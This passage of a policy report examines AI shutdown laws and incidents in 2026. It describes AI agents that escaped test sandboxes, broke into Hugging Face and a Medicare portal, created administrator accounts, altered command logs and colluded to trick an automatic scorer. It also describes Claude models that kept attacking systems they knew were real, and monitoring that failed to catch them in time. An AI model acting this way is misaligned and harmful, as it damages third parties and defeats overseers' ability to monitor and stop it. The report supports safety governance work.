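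Perez therefore treats stopping as an institutional practice as well as a technical device. He asks four questions about it:

- What can people interrupt?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in making and reviewing the decision?

Stopping an escalator is simple because everyone can see the danger and may press the button. In a chemical plant, operators need training to shut the parts down in the right order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line, so staff in different places have to coordinate. An AI agent can present all these difficulties at once, and a capable one might also work around the attempt to stop it. Relying on people with the right knowledge is especially awkward for AI, because those who understand a system best often work for the company that profits from keeping it running.

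Perez, who also analysed some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, looked for answers in forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none of those fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The count depends on which instruments he included, so the proportion can't be generalised to AI rules worldwide. The gaps in the seven are more informative because those rules come closest to addressing the problem. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, similarly find it dangerously unclear in the American proposals who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

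### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for an off-switch. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure.

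According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the start of most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The article specifies what overseers must be able to stop, but not what evidence should prompt them to act or what counts as a safe state. This leaves room for very different systems, but manufacturers have to answer those hard questions themselves. Whether the duty applies depends mainly on how people use a system, not on how capable it is. A program that ranks job applicants will need a stop procedure, while a much more capable general coding agent may not.

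### American bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025), its critics included OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, who complained of "technically infeasible requirements".

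Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems either. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Companies would have to comply if they offered such a system to others and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to

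- stop the model from producing output,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving its work to an earlier version.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and that officials would not get direct access to its servers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a press release, describes the power as applying to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself requires the Secretary to determine that a "covered incident" has already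 occurred, which means one of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down,
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage,
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or
- pursuit by the system of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

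Only one of these requires any harm, so the Secretary could still act before a disaster. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The bill therefore specifies what to preserve, one of the questions that Perez found neglected, but it has no rule on when the company may switch the system back on.

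Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from a system would take in $100 million a day, so the larger fine, a fifth of that, might not make it comply. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could take the company to court.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill might not have covered that incident. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lawyers could dispute that the exemption applies, because the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind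 of testing it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others, but the text applies that condition to the company and not clearly to each system. Congress could settle both points by stating that an incident counts once its effects reach anybody outside the test.

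On 26 November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it to pass before the current Congress ended.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced models to have an off-switch, but would let developers decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, but the bill can still go through the normal process. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

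A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers AI development rather than systems already in use. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep more protective laws.

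### California's proposal for state orders

That dispute matters for California, where Governor Newsom returned to the idea of an off-switch after the incidents of summer 2026. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the four experts he asked in September to advise the state, partly on requiring an emergency shut-off. The state published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that, under these recommendations, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

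CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state government, reports that this power would apply when companies refused to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. The federal bill requires companies to maintain this ability but calls for an audit only after an emergency order. Requiring a demonstration would be a useful addition because developers should prove that a shutdown works before an emergency.

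The recommendations are not binding, and the state cannot order a shutdown under them unless the legislature makes them law. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly with legislators to enact "real shutdown authority".

### Disruption

Many businesses would suffer if a model they depended on disappeared overnight. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because many of them are likely to depend on the same few models. Paul worried that a mandate could apply too broadly, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?"

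The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers this through its high cost thresholds and its milder measures, but it leaves a gap for emergency orders, where disruption matters most. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an emergency order need only be proportionate to the incident. Such an order might be proportionate to the danger from a model and still leave a hospital without software it needs. One added sentence could require the Secretary to weigh both the danger and the disruption.

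The objection is a better argument for preparing for shutdowns than for omitting off-switches. A fault, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy could also make a model unavailable overnight, so customers need a fallback anyway. Barlet advises them to avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider, and Perez recommends fallbacks that do not rely on AI. Without these precautions, shutting a system down becomes more dangerous as more people depend on it, and operators will hesitate longer before doing so.

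### Misuse of the switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is far more likely to use such a power wrongly or create unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency. The order to Anthropic in June gives this some support. According to Perez, officials pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards, but they disclosed no specific national-security finding and did not publish the directive. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

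However, the government issued that order without any law designed for stopping AI. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and court review could restrain officials more than the present arrangement.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides all three, but its trigger is loosely defined. A system that "pursues" an unintended goal could have escaped its operators' control, or it could have passed a software test by deleting the test. The appeal is also slow for an emergency measure. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would then wait up to five days for an answer. No answer would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets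 no deadline for the court's decision. Thierer's objection is therefore a good reason to tighten the definitions and speed up the review, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since officials have already shown that they can force a withdrawal without one.

Thierer also fears that a legal minimum would give companies a "false baseline of safety", which they would meet and never exceed. Guccione takes nearly the opposite view, that customers could rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' assurances. Who is right probably depends on whether the law requires companies to have a tested stop or only to claim in writing that they have one.

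### Infeasibility

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is a sound objection to a switch that would shut down all AI, but a company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, as Anthropic did in June. Withdrawing it would not undo what an agent had already done or stop programs the agent had started elsewhere.

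Time is another obstacle. An order to a developer is useless until somebody knows whose system is responsible, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in July before it knew where the agents came from. The victim of an attack therefore needs its own way to cut off access, whatever powers the government has over developers.

A complete shutdown is infeasible once a model's weights have been released. The final text of SB 1047 therefore limited the full-shutdown duty to models and modified versions under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so a company that had published its weights could not comply with a literal demand to shut the system down. The department could exempt such companies when it revises the definitions, since the bill requires it to consider how developers make their weights available. But the law would then not cover the models that are hardest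 to stop, and the only remaining point of control would be the decision to release them.

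## Incidents: what happened when limits failed or a system had to be stopped

A planned shutdown procedure may go unused in an emergency. Perez analysed the AI Incident Database to find out how often people stop harmful AI systems in practice. The database is a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a nonprofit compiles from published reports.

### How often anyone stopped the system

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the other 1,400. Neither model saw the other's answers. The questions were:

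1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anything have stopped it, and if the means did not exist, was the missing part technical or legal?

The first question removed 187 incidents, which left 1,213. Perez settled most disagreements between the models by rules he had set beforehand, and decided the ones about physical harm and agentic systems himself. He calls a system "agentic" if it pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars.

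In the October 2026 version of his article, he reports that nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent. Of the other 241, a company withdrew its system in 76, a government agency stopped it in 58, a court in 41, a platform or cloud provider in 34, and a technical cut-off inside the system in 32. These technical cut-offs, which are kill switches in the narrow sense, accounted for 13 per cent of stops.

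The rate is low partly because Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop. Yet he records one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two decisions look alike, so the rule seems hard to apply consistently. A catalogue of harms will also contain few prompt stops, because a system that somebody stops in time may do nothing worth reporting.

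In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, but this generous standard includes stops that would have needed technology nobody had yet built, such as a system that could have recognised the white trailer that a Tesla on Autopilot drove under in 2016.

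In 506 of the 632 cases, the missing part was legal or institutional. For example, American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, for years after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. The pattern reverses for physical harms and for agentic systems:

| | Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Missing part was legal or institutional |
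|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 538 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 59 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 35 | 14% |

The last row is based on few incidents. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents, so the figure is better evidence about vehicles than about language models with tools.

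The high legal share depends on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. In the extreme case, if every legal gap among the informational harms were reclassified as technical, the legal share of all 632 incidents would fall from 80 to 43 per cent.

The coding has weaknesses too. The models initially agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. His finding that most harmful systems kept running still seems to hold, since deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share to about 86 per cent.

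### The Hugging Face intrusion

All of the four cases that follow came to light after Perez took his data. In the best documented, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security faults. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox instead. The agents had no direct internet connection and were not supposed to communicate with each other, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI gives this sequence of events in 2026:

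| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices both. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a security test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop the test. |
| 5–6 July | After the package service fails, responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
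| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A further alert, about OpenAI's own systems, leads responders to start shutting down the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test completely. |

The agents escaped on their own, using previously unknown faults in the package service, but OpenAI's choices made this more likely. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents.

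METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research found in the records at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work so that they could trick it.

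Hugging Face ended the attack from its side and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to the police. It may also have been lucky, because METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply afterwards.

Cutting off the agents protected only Hugging Face. Tests continued at OpenAI for six more days, and on 19 July agents broke into more of the company's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their sandbox and created an administrator account.

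What the agents had set up remained in place after their runs were ended. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Some of the agents active on 19 July came from a different model, and they had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents left behind. OpenAI therefore had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the agents.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

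OpenAI's public statement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total.

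Each model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

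Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is convincing as an account of how the models got out, since none of them had to break anything to reach the internet. It explains less of what they did once they had evidence that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked the same organisation in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the target was real, and in every run it carried on.
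- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software on a public site, where 15 systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The site's own security system removed the software.
- **An internal test model** broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped without any prompting.

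Anthropic says the models that carried on assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. But its description of the Opus 4.7 incident mentions that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

The internal test model was the newest of the three, which Anthropic sees as some reason for optimism. The company also warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different targets and evidence, and one run in which a model stopped is not enough to establish a trend.

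False information about the test probably weakened any restraint the models had. A model that cares about not harming real people can act on that concern only if it can tell real people from fictional ones, and the instructions misled it about this. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if they had been told they had internet access, and that clear limits on which systems they could attack would probably have kept them off the internet altogether. Operators who restrict what a system knows about its situation should therefore check whether its good behaviour depends on the facts they are withholding.

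### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

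This agent overcame the portal's own protection, whereas Anthropic's models had gone through an open connection. Nobody stopped the agent, and OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. By then it was too late to stop the agent, and the remaining task was to warn the portal's owner so that it could fix the fault.

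That took another month. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Staff read the message a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had learned that it is better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

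KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The alarm evidently shortened the delay but did not prevent the breach.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

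Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed any request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, after somebody demonstrated a way round the filters, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic successfully withdrew it along with Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, and restored access in stages over the next 19 days.

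Several things made this easier than stopping the agents at OpenAI. The order named the models, and Anthropic ran them as a service that it could switch off. Officials were responding to a weakness in a limit, so nobody had to detect a system misbehaving or work out whose it was. Fable 5 also had no task of its own for the withdrawal to interrupt. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a company could stop an agent that had already broken into other people's computers.

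Even a company that holds every copy of a model may lose track of some. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face attack was shut down. Six days later, they found another version still running.

### The time it takes to notice

In the three cases where a model broke into real systems, the developer could have stopped the runs as soon as it knew about them. It found out late:

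| | Breach | Developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

About 281 hours passed from when OpenAI's agents returned to the internet until responders began to stop them. Detection took 276 of those hours and the response less than 6. Faster detection would therefore have helped far more than a faster off-switch. Halving the detection time would have saved nearly 6 days, compared with under 3 hours for halving the response time.

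Detection has to be very fast to prevent harm of this kind. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Victims may also struggle to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face noticed its breach, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached had missed the intrusions.

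Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and the responders identified the right test. Eight days later, others found that agents had taken control of an internal service, yet the tests were running again within two days. The leaders responsible for incidents had seen the evidence and could have stopped the tests, but OpenAI says they did not understand at the time that agents were communicating with each other.

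OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. These rules reverse the default that applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. They will interrupt some harmless research, but that seems reasonable when testing dangerous abilities.

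OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it concluded this, so a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. The 30 minutes also start only when the system flags something.

Monitoring depends on accurate records, and the agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found that agents had altered command results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the monitors use different records from those METR received. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and that there was little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people. METR also found that the agents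 showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning, which openly described what they were doing.

### Whether any system resisted a stop

OpenAI's account does not mention any agent trying to keep its run going when responders ended it. This is weak evidence that none did, because nobody independent has checked the account. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, six days before the responders began to stop the tests. The responders also shut the tests down from outside instead of asking the agents to stop, so the incident can't show whether the agents would have complied with a request, as most models did in laboratory tests.

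The agents got around the restrictions again within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July. Operators who tighten a limit and leave the system running are relying on the new limit to stop agents that have already got past the old one.

METR also describes behaviour that looks like the opposite of self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test. Several crashed or ended their own runs while doing so, and the information they gained went to the other agents. In Russell's coffee example, the robot has to keep running for the coffee to be fetched, whereas these agents' shared project could continue without any one of them. This may be worse for operators, because stopping one agent would have had almost no effect on the project. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop all runs of a given type at once.

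Perez classified only two of the 1,213 incidents in his study as cases of systems resisting being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither description suggests a system that was planning to stay switched on. The low count is not very reassuring, though, because only about 10 per cent of the incidents involved agentic systems.

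### What incident records leave out

An incident enters the records only if somebody notices it and makes it public. When Perez collected his data in May, nobody knew that at least one of Anthropic's models had broken into a real organisation's systems in April. Stops that prevented harm are missing because they seldom make news. The records therefore omit both the best and the worst cases of control, so a rate calculated from them, such as Perez's 80 per cent, does not apply to AI systems in general.

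Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 is unusual because it also counts the runs that went well. However, it covers only one company's security tests and includes only the breaches that the company's reviewers recognised.

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies responsible. Anthropic planned to publish a transcript of only one incident at first, to protect the organisations affected. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from its report. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. But it also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions. Much of the Medicare timeline is public only because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages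 in response to a senator's request.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

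Legal duties to report could fill some of the gaps. CalMatters reports that California's expert panel proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If a 48-hour deadline had covered the Medicare breach and run from the day of discovery, it would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the note, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach.
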